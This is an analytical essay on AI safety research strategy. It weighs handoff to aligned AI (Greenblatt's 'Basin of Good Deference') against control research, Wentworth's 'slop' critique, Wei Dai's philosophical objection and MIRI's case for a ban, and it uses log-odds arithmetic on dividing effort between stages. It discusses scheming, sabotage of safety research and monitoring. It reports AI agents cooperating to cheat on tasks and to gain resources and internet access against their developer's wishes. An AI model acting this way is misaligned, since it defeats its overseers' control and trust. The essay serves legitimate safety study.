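Companies could learn something from smaller tests that vary how well people supervise the AI in training and measure how much its behaviour depends on that. If slightly worse supervision makes the AI much worse at hard tasks, the company should not expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can supervise. Greenblatt thinks tests could give a decent amount of guidance for improving an AI, but not high confidence that it is safe. He expects the work to be "a huge mess" if a company must do it all in a few months, because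 it depends on human judgement that AI cannot easily speed up until people trust the AI.

### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AI to take over safety research does not have to be perfect if it will improve its successors. Greenblatt says that AIs are in the *Basin of Good Deference* when they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects, while avoiding catastrophe. A company would then only have to get its first such AI into the basin, and later generations would correct the remaining faults.

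The idea extends an older argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* An ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion is likely to persist. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even when it doesn't yet share them perfectly, so its mistakes can shrink from one generation to the next. Greenblatt adds wisdom and competence because an AI that sincerely wanted to help could still make a catastrophic decision.

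Staying in the basin takes effort beyond the work of making AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this extra effort the *deference-goodness tax* and measures it relative to the effort spent on capability. The tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could be ten times the capability effort or more.

As an invented example, suppose the AIs need two months of capability work before they can deal with dangers from rivals. A rival also needs two months from the same starting point and does no safety work. If the AIs have fixed resources and can do only one kind of work at a time, any extra safety work uses up some of their lead time.

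| Extra safety effort, relative to capability work | Total time | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 1 month |
| 100% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 times | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 20 months |

In this example, the one to twelve months of lead time in the *AI 2040* roadmap would allow extra effort equal to 50% to 600% of the capability work. But the company will already have used some of its lead to prepare the handoff. If it starts with six months and uses four, the remaining two months allow only 100%.

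The AIs may be able to gain more time. Greenblatt suggests they could help the company coordinate with rivals, argue for new policies or share better safety methods. He also expects safety work to benefit more than capability work when AI labour becomes plentiful relative to computing power, so the extra effort safety requires should become relatively smaller. In a crisis, the AIs could put less effort into safety and accept more risk.

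Greenblatt thinks that if the AIs get a good start, they have a pretty high chance of managing the risks with only small or moderate lead time, such as one month. He puts the chance at ">90%?", a judgement not based on an experiment or formal model. In the example above, one month is enough only if the extra effort is no more than 50% or the AIs gain time as they go.

The 90% estimate also assumes a good start. If a company had a 50% chance of a good start, and always failed without one, its overall chance of success would be 45%. Greenblatt also does not recommend planning for only a single month. In an earlier discussion of Anthropic's plans, he wanted AIs to have more than three years after a handoff before anyone needed to build substantially superhuman systems.

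### Why the plan could fail

Greenblatt is pretty confident that something like the basin exists, though he says it is unclear how it works or how easily AIs could get into it. If it doesn't exist, people could still defer to AI on other tasks, but they could not rely on AI to make later handoffs safe. They would need another end point, such as a very long pause. He thinks it is more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist.

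Jeremy Gillen criticises the idea of a corrigibility basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He describes the basin as an abstract account of how a design is improved by engineers who test it, understand what went wrong and fix it. He says they need the AI to be corrigible because otherwise it would have reasons to interfere. If that is all the basin is, the comparison with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl by itself is too comforting, because someone has to find and understand a fault in an AI before fixing it. AIs would have most trouble doing this in conceptual research, which is also where a handoff most needs sound judgement.

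The same weakness affects an AI that aims at slightly the wrong thing. People can still redirect it if it is corrigible. But if it pursues its own idea of a good future, it will use that idea to decide what to correct, and its successors will become more reliable at pursuing the wrong aim. Greenblatt prefers corrigibility because it preserves people's options while they are still unsure what they want.

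Another objection is that people who don't know how to align powerful AI cannot train an AI to do it for them. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer's follow-up essay, summarises this as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes the concern to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, and John Wentworth. Clymer proposes small steps, in which people train an AI on work they can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to slightly harder work. Whether it carries over to conceptual research depends partly on how well people can check such research. Greenblatt has no proven method for getting an AI to do conceptual research well either, and says that training on behaviour alone may be a very bad approach to some of it.

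The company developing the AI could also be an obstacle. An honest AI with good judgement might tell its developers that they had been reckless, which would give them a reason to train the honesty out. It might also advise them to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. In such a company, an AI that was ready for handoff could still do little good.

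Greenblatt himself says that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. He recommends one mainly when a company has run out of alternatives and the next developer in line would probably do worse. If time were extremely short, he thinks even handing off to an AI that was probably scheming could make sense as a last resort. The case for preparing a handoff is therefore much stronger than the case for relying on one. A company that never intends to hand off may still be forced to, and preparation would improve its chances.

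### What this position would start now

Researchers who prepare for handoff share much of their agenda with those who put early systems first. Both want to detect and prevent scheming, and both want early AI to do much of the work. Greenblatt belongs to both groups. In his account of deference, he thinks somewhat more of the default risk at handoff comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. But he thinks scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk when a developer takes reasonable precautions and has months of lead time.

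The two positions differ on when to start work that has little use until an AI is close to taking over safety research. Someone who puts early systems first could leave most of this work to researchers of that period, who will be better equipped. Someone preparing for handoff would start now. They would develop tests of judgement and conceptual ability, and study how far good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. They would also study how an AI's dispositions change over training and long projects, and build training tasks that improve its conceptual research without making it more dangerous in other ways.

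Companies have commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions on short tasks that people can check, and Redwood Research expects them to succeed. They have much less commercial reason to improve its judgement on questions without feedback, and no immediate one to prevent scheming, since an AI that patiently hides its aims still looks like a good product. Outside researchers therefore add most by working on what products don't immediately need. Carlsmith also argues for starting early because AI usually improves most at tasks that developers have specifically worked on, and alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can judge new work.

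Some of this work will become outdated. Today's models may have different faults from the first AI capable of taking over safety research, so a training method that works on them could fail later. Tests should stay useful for longer, particularly those based on problems that people have already thought through. Greenblatt wants researchers to start building them, and he suggests drawing on unpublished work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that have done a lot of conceptual research. An AI could try to reproduce or improve on their findings. The organisations would have to keep that work out of training data from now on, because researchers can't test whether an AI could have reached a finding itself if it has already read it.

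## The case that early AI will not solve the later problem

Researchers who put early systems first and those who prepare for handoff both expect AI to do much of the work of making later AI safe. Their critics think this step is the most likely to fail. A company could keep its early systems from doing any harm, get a lot of research out of them, and still not know how to align the AI it builds next.

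### Wentworth's argument about slop

The fullest version is John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Wentworth starts with a simplified world that has only two kinds of AI, early transformative AI and superintelligence, and reasons as follows:

1. Superintelligence will very probably kill people or permanently disempower them unless someone solves some hard technical problems first. Nobody yet knows how to solve them.
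2. Early transformative AI is much weaker, so most of the risk doesn't come from it.
3. What people mainly need from early AI is therefore a solution to the alignment of superintelligence.
4. The likeliest failure is that early AI produces slop and a company mistakes it for a solution.
5. An AI can produce slop without scheming, so measures against scheming don't prevent this failure.

He concludes that control research has little effect on the risk of human extinction. He assumes that control research addresses only scheming in early AI, which he believes is true of nearly all of it.

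Wentworth hears many researchers put the chance of doom at 2% to 20% because they think early AI is that likely to scheme successfully. He finds those numbers sensible for that one event, but he expects most of the danger to come later.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Wentworth imagines an alignment team that asks its AI how to align superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance, but nobody can test it properly without building a superintelligence and risking everyone's death. The team has worked only on near-term AI, so it is poorly equipped to notice the flaw. The company adopts the answer, lets its AI improve itself faster, and discovers the mistake too late or not at all.

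He describes several variants. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments that its favourite ideas will work. The team may ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get reasoning that sounds good but has a fatal gap, since an argument that convinces these researchers is much easier to find than a real solution. Someone may examine the AI and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, which doesn't make its proposal better. In other variants the company is at fault because it never consults its alignment team, wants the team only for show, or implements a simplified version that doesn't work.

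One commenter objected that the company's faults are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix, and that the other variants could make any kind of safety research fail. Wentworth replied that technical understanding changes how organisations behave. In a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, company leaders can use what researchers know, regulators can write rules based on it, and average researchers can work without fooling themselves. This is a good reply for a company that sincerely wants a solution but can't recognise one, but it is weaker for a company that never seeks one.

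### Why a capable AI could still produce slop

Another commenter asked why anyone would expect slop from an AI that was solving old puzzles in physics and biology. Wentworth expects the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and produce slop on alignment. Ability on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to problems whose answers are hard to verify. Training could widen the gap, because people's judgements have predictable biases when they can't verify an answer, and an answer that fits those biases can score higher than a good one. If most experts share a mistake, an AI that learns from their approval may repeat it, even if it could have recognised that a few dissenters were right.

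Wentworth disagreed with the commenter's view that an AI at least as good at alignment research as a person would surely know when it was writing slop. A language model that can imitate an excellent researcher can also imitate a mediocre one, and while doing so has no particular reason to consider what the better researcher would write. Even an AI that understood the problem would need a reason to avoid it, and ordinary training doesn't supply one.

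Wentworth supports his prediction with a pattern he saw in early 2025. AI did its most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, and it got worse as answers became harder to check. OpenAI's figures from 2026 fit this pattern, since its agents monitor training runs well but still struggle with research judgement. But Wentworth is cautious about extending the pattern. His best guess was that strong AI would need another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he thinks extrapolating from current AI to a different kind makes much less sense.

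### The chain of generations

Development would probably have more than two stages, and Wentworth says the difficulty then applies at each one. The last generation of AI before superintelligence has to work out how to align superintelligence. The generation before that has to make sure its successor doesn't kill anyone and does this research properly. The same holds for every earlier generation, and for the people who build the first one.

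Suppose the chain has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of going well. The whole chain then succeeds about one time in three. This invented example probably exaggerates the problem, because a chain with more steps has smaller ones, and a good start should improve the chances of later steps. Greenblatt describes the same kind of chain in his Basin of Good Deference, but he expects each generation to leave the next better placed. He could be right if the first AIs can tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they will teach their successors the same mistakes, and later generations will have no obvious reason to notice.

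### Better research as a goal in itself

In reply to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris defended his 20% share for control and defined control more broadly than Wentworth does, including getting useful research out of a scheming AI. His team had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes because that problem was technically simpler, but it hoped to work more on getting useful research. He is also enthusiastic about work on getting good research from AI that isn't scheming, though he wouldn't call it control.

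This is a better argument for research on early systems than for control. If slop is the most likely failure, the most valuable work is getting good research from an AI that means no harm, and learning how to recognise good research. People can do that work at the first stage, but by Shlegeris's definition most of it is not control research. Wentworth's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to move people from control to research quality as to move them away from early systems.

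Other commenters reject the third premise. One says early AI only has to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which is notably easier than aligning superintelligence. Another considers this a promising approach and doubts that it needs whole new research agendas. A sceptic in the same exchange agrees that the easier target makes things much better and withdraws part of an earlier criticism, but is still nervous about trusting an AI enough to stop monitoring it. That nervousness seems justified. Clymer and Greenblatt chose this easier target for handoff, and slop is still a danger there because people have to decide whether the successor reasons well about things they can't check.

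Alex Mallen, another participant, calls the essay the clearest account he knows of how slop could lead to disaster, but he thinks it gives too little weight to another way to succeed. AIs more capable than the first transformative ones, but short of superintelligence, might produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous. If people believed that evidence, they would be more careful, and early AI would have helped without solving alignment. Mallen thinks control research would help a little with this and other research would help more. Someone else in the discussion expects arms-race pressure to outweigh people's fear.

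### An unfinished debate

About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth explained why he had never answered Shlegeris. He felt that Shlegeris had accepted the limits he described and had added only that scheming seemed intuitively important. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement but had not argued it out. He thought "not every debate is worth having" and was content to leave it there.

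In the original discussion, Wentworth gave several reasons to doubt the standard story of successful scheming. The AIs that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Reading an AI's written reasoning may still catch most schemes at that level. Scheming may not arise by default, or may fail because the AIs don't fully cooperate. The future may also be stranger than either side imagines. He thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the standard story. One critic thought it crazy that a huge number of AIs that clever could scheme without it mattering much. Slop would also be harder to deal with if some of it were deliberate.

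Events in 2026 have weakened one of Wentworth's reasons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a look back at the year since the book of the same name, describes swarms of OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Early AIs can evidently cooperate quite well against their developer's wishes. But an AI that cheats on its current task may have no hidden long-term aim, so Wentworth could still be right that full scheming is not the main obstacle.

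Wentworth told Xu that researchers should work on bottlenecks. He thinks the bottleneck is a deep understanding of the subject, which he pursues through theory. He grants that Xu's uncertainty about where the bottlenecks are would be a reasonable excuse for spreading the effort, but he thinks researchers already know enough to identify them. He and Xu did not settle this disagreement either.

### Wei Dai's philosophical objection

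Wentworth mainly worries that people will fail to recognise bad answers. Wei Dai mainly worries that people may not even agree on what would make an answer good, because some parts of alignment are philosophical. One philosophical question is what it means to help someone whose wishes conflict or would change with more thought.

In his reply to Xu, Wei Dai expects controlled but misaligned AIs to help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify. He thinks the philosophically confusing parts would still be a bottleneck, and that the AIs might persuade some people to trust work they shouldn't. He therefore sees the plan as a bet that alignment has no philosophically confusing parts, and he asks how its supporters could know that. He suspects that some people will go ahead with it because they rarely feel confused by philosophy.

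He makes a similar objection to the plan of aligning early AI with methods that won't work on stronger AI, then using that AI to align its successors. He still thinks this plan is better than relying on control, because people who align a weak system may learn something about the harder problem. In a 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI could help build stronger systems faster long before it could help with the questions he considers hardest.

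Greenblatt replied that a lot of very helpful alignment work is not held up by conceptual problems, and that research agendas with few such problems could go very far. He also doubts that judging the results is as hard as Wei Dai thinks.

The first of these points is right, and it justifies using early AI for a good deal of safety work. But it doesn't fully answer Wei Dai, because Greenblatt's own target for handoff includes competent philosophy. Tests on problems people have already solved would help, but the AI would still have to be good at problems where nobody knows the answer.

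Xu wants to leave as many confusing philosophical questions as possible to the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity is safe enough to think at length before it commits to anything permanent. Controlled AI would help produce AIs that keep humanity's options open until then. Postponement works for questions about what the future should ultimately contain, but less well for questions such as whether a particular AI really wants to be corrected, which a company has to answer before it hands over any power.

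In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research, but he rejects the idea that people must build an AI they would trust as dictator of the universe, whose values would have to be exactly right. Dropping that requirement makes the philosophical task smaller, though an AI still has to be competent at the philosophy that remains.

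Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons to expect philosophically competent AI. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could make fast progress. AI can plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. And superintelligent AIs could devise ways of producing such AI. The last reason doesn't help with Wei Dai's problem, which concerns AI that has to do the work before superintelligence exists. The imitation argument is more useful, since an AI that only matched thoughtful people could make sensible decisions without having solved philosophy.

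Wei Dai later built on his objection in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until someone has solved it. He thinks work on legible problems may do more harm than good, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. He would have researchers make the obscure problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them and more important than working on either kind directly. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems he has tried to make legible to others, including the need for philosophically competent AI in AI-assisted safety research.

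He also gives what he takes to be Paul Christiano's counterargument, that solving an obscure problem may first require solving a more legible one. For example, researchers might have to learn how to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Wei Dai's rule is also hard to apply to scheming, because company leaders may understand the idea but fail to recognise scheming in their own AI.

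### Habryka's question about what the AI is for

Oliver Habryka complains that few people have worked out what they would ask early AI to do, even if it could do good research. In the discussion of Xu's post, he said that anyone who defends control has to explain how these AIs would bring about a global moratorium or make unprecedented progress on the hard parts of alignment. In his experience, people who start thinking about control rarely address either task and mostly come up with new commercial applications, which he expects to make matters worse.

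*How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* lists three ways controlled AI could lead to lasting safety. It could help people become less confused about alignment and devise a complete plan. It could do some specific task that would let people control much smarter AI. Or it could make international coordination easier, for example through frightening demonstrations. Without one of these, the piece argues, control makes people richer until it fails. The piece also raises the worry that the approach gives researchers a constant reason to want more capable AI, because a more capable AI will do more of the work they hope for.

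Habryka and Greenblatt spent most of their conversation on whether people could get any useful work from a scheming AI. Greenblatt was about 70% confident that training would basically succeed with about 10,000 examples, even on long tasks and with an AI whose reasoning people couldn't read. Habryka was much more pessimistic. But when Greenblatt discussed a similar case involving human workers, he stressed that he meant results that look good, which might not be good. So even success here would leave people with Wentworth's problem. They ran out of time before discussing what the AIs would do and whether it would be enough.

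That October, a commenter on Xu's post asked Redwood to describe a useful AI, what it would do, and how likely people were to be able to control it. The reply described three levels of AI, from one about as clever as a decent software engineer to one slightly smarter than any human, with control probably breaking down by the third level. Redwood had still written nothing on the likelihood of control, and had not yet written its planned account of the uses.

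Habryka's complaint was fair in 2024 but is less so now. Greenblatt's account of deference and the *AI 2040* roadmap, both from 2026, describe in much more detail what a company should do with early AI. The plans for using AI to win a moratorium are still less detailed than the plans for research. Habryka thinks work on both is tractable and would like people to do it before the AI arrives.

### The case for stopping

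The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the technical side of alignment for two decades, goes further. It argues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025) that people should not build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that they can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

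MIRI calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI "similarly unsound" to plans for deceiving a superintelligence or using a misaligned one safely. That judgement applies to controlled AI and doesn't rule out a handoff to aligned AI, but MIRI's other arguments count against handoff too. It says that many of the problems of aligning superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt. Tests wouldn't show whether they had succeeded, because an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does.

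MIRI also expects AI to spend little time near the level of the best human scientists. It points to Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. If AI improved at research that quickly, people would have almost no time to use early AI before it became much more capable. So far, AI has improved more slowly at research than it did at Go. AI agents have been useful in parts of AI research for some time while still failing at others, and MIRI expects weaker AI to have such a mixture of skills. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is a reason not to count on the slower pace continuing.

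MIRI thinks even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few people can tell a deadly proposal from a safe one. Someone would have to identify those people among many who have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. They would then need the power to reject every proposal if all of them were bad. This is close to Wentworth's worry about slop, except that people write much of the slop themselves. More AI labour would give the same few judges more proposals to read.

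MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and limiting advanced AI work to a small number of monitored sites. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Exame in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that the solution is political. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring, and he thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough. He compares company safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

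On this view, people should win a long delay before working out how to divide researchers between the two stages. Technical work would continue during the delay, and MIRI thinks that work could easily take several generations of researchers.

Greenblatt's best reply is that a solution can reduce the risk without being final. He thinks ordinary experiments, done with huge amounts of AI labour, might cut the risk of failing to produce a trustworthy expert-level AI by roughly a factor of four, say from 60% to 15%, even if nobody could be confident of success. The factor is only an illustration, and it concerns AI at about the level of human experts, where developers may survive a mistake, while MIRI's 90% concerns superintelligence. Both could be right, in which case the sensible use of trustworthy expert-level AI would be to keep delaying superintelligence.

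They agree on more than this exchange suggests. In the dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt guessed that it would be better to seriously restrict AI scaling immediately, if that were possible. MIRI thinks the world is extremely unlikely to have as much time as alignment may need. Soares is somewhat more hopeful about the politics and notes that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

A researcher who supports a ban still has to consider what to do if governments don't agree to one. Even with a ban, people would have to decide how to use AI below the limit. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* would support a pause but still want controlled AI to help with the research during that time.

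## How the risk at each stage should shape the split

The dispute between Wentworth and Shlegeris involves both how dangerous each stage is and whether work on early systems also makes later ones safer. Simple arithmetic helps to separate these two questions.

### Surviving two stages

Let p1 be the probability that early transformative AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Let p2 be the probability that later AI does so, given that humanity came through the early stage. Humanity has to survive both stages, so its overall chance of survival is

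S = (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* used this arithmetic to answer Wentworth. The commenter set p1 at 10%, within the range Wentworth finds sensible for successful early scheming, and p2 at 99%. They then supposed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut p1 to 5%, and that a billion spent on aligning superintelligence would cut p2 to 98%.

| Extra spending | Calculation | Survival, in chances per 1,000 | Gain |
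|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.01 | 9 | – |
| A billion on control | 0.95 × 0.01 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| A billion on alignment | 0.90 × 0.02 | 18 | 9 |
| A billion on each | 0.95 × 0.02 | 19 | 10 |

The commenter concluded that alignment and control research are both very cost-effective and deserve billions, so Wentworth's two-stage picture is not really a case against control research. That follows if there is enough money for both. But a donor with only one billion dollars would get 18 times as much from alignment as from control, which is close to Wentworth's argument. On the same assumptions, roughly the first ten billion dollars should all go to alignment, because p2 would stay above 10% until that much had been spent.

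The result depends heavily on how much a billion dollars can lower p2. If it cut p2 only from 99% to 98.95%, alignment would add 0.45 chances in a thousand, and control would be a slightly better use of the money. Someone who puts p2 at 99% because the problem looks almost impossible might well expect so little progress.

### Why the larger risk usually comes first

The commenter chose the figures by assuming that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either stage. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. A 10% risk means odds of 9 to 1, and doubling them to 18 to 1 leaves a risk of 5.3%. A 99% risk means odds of 1 to 99, and doubling those leaves a risk of 98%. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling adds the same amount to them.

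Equal gains in log-odds are worth more at the more dangerous stage. Write s for the chance of surviving one stage, so that its risk is p = 1 − s, and write L = ln(s/(1 − s)) for the log-odds. Then:

1. A small rise in L increases s at the rate ds/dL = s(1 − s).
2. Dividing by s gives the proportional increase, (1/s)(ds/dL) = 1 − s = p.
3. S is the product of the two survival chances, so it grows by the same proportion as whichever one improves.

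A small gain in log-odds at the early stage therefore raises S in proportion to p1, and the same gain at the later stage raises it in proportion to p2.

Suppose the risk is 10% at the early stage and 20% at the later stage, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Doubling the odds of surviving the early stage raises that chance to 0.947 × 0.8 = 0.758. Doubling the odds for the later stage instead cuts its risk to 11.1% and raises the chance of surviving both to 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.80, about twice the gain.

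Other ways of measuring progress give the same ranking. Halving p1 would raise S to 0.76, while halving p2 would raise it to 0.81. Taking five percentage points off p1 would also raise S to 0.76, and taking them off p2 would raise it to 0.765, so in that case the choice hardly matters.

This result is relevant to Wentworth's complaint that control research doesn't address a bottleneck. Xu replied, in *Mark Xu's Shortform*, that to make a sum small, you should work on the term that effort reduces fastest, which may not be the largest. That is right in general, but if effort improves the log-odds equally at both stages, the largest risk is also the one most worth working on. If control counts as early-stage work, Xu's guess of an even split is then justified only if control has some other advantage, such as being more tractable and neglected, as he claims. With an early risk of 10% and a later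 risk of 20%, an extra researcher would have to improve the log-odds twice as much at the early stage as at the later one to be equally valuable at both. If the later risk were 99%, the improvement would have to be about ten times as much.

### When work on early systems also lowers later risk

The calculation so far assumes that work on early systems leaves p2 unchanged, which people who would put early systems first deny.

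If the risks are again 10% and 20%, but managing early AI well both doubles the early-stage odds and lowers p2 to 15%, S becomes 0.947 × 0.85 = 0.805. This is slightly more than the 0.80 from working on the later stage directly, so early-stage work now ranks first even though the starting risks haven't changed.

Early-stage work can be the better choice even if its by-product is smaller than the benefit of direct work. In this example, direct work cuts p2 by 8.9 points, and early-stage work is better if it cuts p2 by more than 4.4 points, about half as much. In general, if a fraction k of any early-stage gain in log-odds carries over to the later stage, early-stage work is better when p1 + k × p2 > p2, or k > 1 − p1/p2. If p2 is 99%, k has to exceed about 0.9. So the more dangerous someone thinks later AI is, the more of the early-stage gain has to carry over before they should work on early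 systems first.

The link could also be negative. Wei Dai warned Xu that better control could speed up the race between developers. If that raised p2 from 20% to 25%, S would fall to 0.947 × 0.75 = 0.71, and humanity would be worse off than if nobody had done the work.

The disagreement is mainly about this link. Two people could agree that p1 is 10% and p2 is 20% and still recommend opposite splits, because one expects early AI to do sound alignment research and the other expects it to produce slop.

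In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one critic of control expects almost no benefit from it unless the plan includes a pause, because developers will use AI to speed up their work on superintelligence at least as much as others use it for alignment. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take 20 more years and superintelligence 10. If AI speeds up both tenfold, alignment takes two years and superintelligence one, so alignment still comes too late.

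Another participant replied that scheming AIs would probably hold back more on safety research than on capability research. Someone objected that an early AI might have as much to fear from superintelligence as people do. The same person also noted a better reason to expect this difference, which is that poor capability research is easier to notice than poor safety research. Preventing sabotage should therefore help safety research more, though perhaps not by enough to close the gap.

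A commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* gives an example with AI too weak to take over. Suppose an imperfectly aligned AI cheats on 10% of difficult, hard-to-oversee tasks, and control measures reduce this to 2%. If a research project depends on 20 such tasks and one undetected cheat would ruin it, the chance of avoiding any rises from about 12% to 67%. Controlling early AI would then greatly improve the research it produces, provided that monitoring catches most of what goes wrong.

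Control would catch much less slop than sabotage. One participant in the debate with Wentworth suggested that scheming might be five to ten times less important than slop, but that people may still have to solve both before early AI can do useful, careful work. Suppose slop has an 80% chance of ruining early AI's alignment research, and sabotage has a 10% chance. The research then has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of succeeding. Eliminating sabotage raises this to 20%, while halving the chance of slop raises it to 54%. People who agree with Wentworth about slop can therefore expect little from control and still expect a great deal from research that improves early AI's work.

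There is now some experimental evidence that the link exists for measurable problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures (problems such as deception and flattery). The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved the models' general ability. Public tests already measure these failures, so the result doesn't show how strong the link would be for conceptual research.

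### Tractability and diminishing returns

Even if later AI is the greater danger, it may still be best for some people to work on early AI, because each additional researcher at a stage usually adds less than the one before. Suppose every doubling of the people working on a stage adds the same amount to the log-odds that it goes well, and both stages are equally tractable. Adding one person to 100 then raises the log-odds about half as much as adding one to 50. If there is no link between the stages, the best split is in the ratio p1 to p2, where p1 and p2 are the risks that remain at the first and second stages after the work is done.

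| Remaining risks | Early-stage share, no link | Early-stage share, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 = 10%, p2 = 5% | 67% | 71% |
| p1 = 10%, p2 = 20% | 33% | 50% |
| p1 = 10%, p2 = 99% | 9% | 38% |

These shares are illustrative, but they show how much a moderate link matters when later AI is very dangerous. Tractability can matter as much. If there were no link and early-stage work were three times as effective as later-stage work, the early-stage share in the second row would rise from 33% to 60%.

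*I think alignment work is more promising than control work* reaches its 8:1 ratio by similar reasoning, though it compares alignment with control rather than one stage with another. Its author guesses that alignment work would be about four times as valuable as control work if equal numbers of people did each. About four times as many people already work on alignment, which would normally favour the next control researcher by the same factor. But the author expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, and so reduces that factor to two. Alignment is then still twice as good at the present 4:1 ratio, so the author would double the ratio to 8:1.

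The value for control is low partly because the author expects control to matter only within a narrow range of capability, and its benefit is the total alignment research AI does within that range. The author imagines a capability scale on which an AI could break out at 200 points, and basic control measures raise that threshold to 225. AI could do a lot of research if it takes a year to pass through those 25 points, but little if it takes a few weeks.

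The author describes some of these figures as based on "vibes" and doesn't think it's egregious for a split to be off by a factor of two. By that standard the existing 4:1 ratio is acceptable, so the calculation is a weak reason to move many people.

### Estimates people have offered

The published figures for p1 and p2 are personal judgements about events that have never happened. They depend partly on how hard governments and companies will try to prevent a catastrophe.

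The best split depends heavily on where the chance of successful early scheming falls in Wentworth's range of 2% to 20%. If p2 is 20%, progress on the later stage is ten times as valuable as progress on the early stage when the early risk is 2%, and equally valuable when it is 20%. If p2 is 99%, progress on the later stage is about fifty times as valuable when the early risk is 2%, and five times as valuable when it is 20%. His conclusion therefore holds across his range for early AI, as long as later AI is as dangerous as he thinks and the link is weak.

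Paul Christiano's guesses instead put more of the risk at the earlier stage. He gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover. Of that, 15 percentage points were for takeover by AI systems that people build, including anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. The remaining seven points make p2 about 8% for a world that survives that long. On these figures, equal progress is worth almost twice as much at the earlier stage, even without a link. But his earlier period includes AI that is ready to replace researchers, so some of the 15 points belong to the second stage as defined here.

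Greenblatt comes closer to estimating the link. He guesses that the risk of takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if researchers did a very good job on a huge amount of ordinary experimental safety research once much more powerful AI exists. He says this needs some conceptual work but no deep new understanding, and he admits that the total reduction is unclear. If we use his figures for p2 and set p1 to 10%, S rises from 0.45 to 0.855. Almost any plan that achieved this would justify putting most of the effort into early systems.

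A critic replied that a 90% cut in risk can't be right, because the separate lines of research are likely to succeed or fail together. Four independent measures that each halve the risk would take it from 50% to about 3%. But if there is a 20% chance that they all rest on the same mistake and achieve nothing, and they otherwise reduce the risk to 5%, the overall risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%, nearly three times Greenblatt's figure. S would still be 0.77, far above 0.45, so the objection weakens the link but doesn't remove it.

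The critic added that mistakes in implementing control would create further risk. The critic also wasn't sure that AI would save any work after counting the work of supervising it and dealing with its slop and possible misalignment. Greenblatt agreed that this was unclear and said his view that AI would help was only a current best guess.

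## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

Early AI can make later AI safer only if someone can tell its good alignment research from slop. How hard that is depends on the kind of research.

### Research with and without feedback

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. On a *number-go-up* task, the researcher only has to raise a score that somebody has already chosen. In *normal science*, researchers design and interpret their own experiments, and later experiments can prove them wrong. Carlsmith counts both as empirical. Conceptual research gets much less feedback, and mathematical proofs don't help much in judging it.

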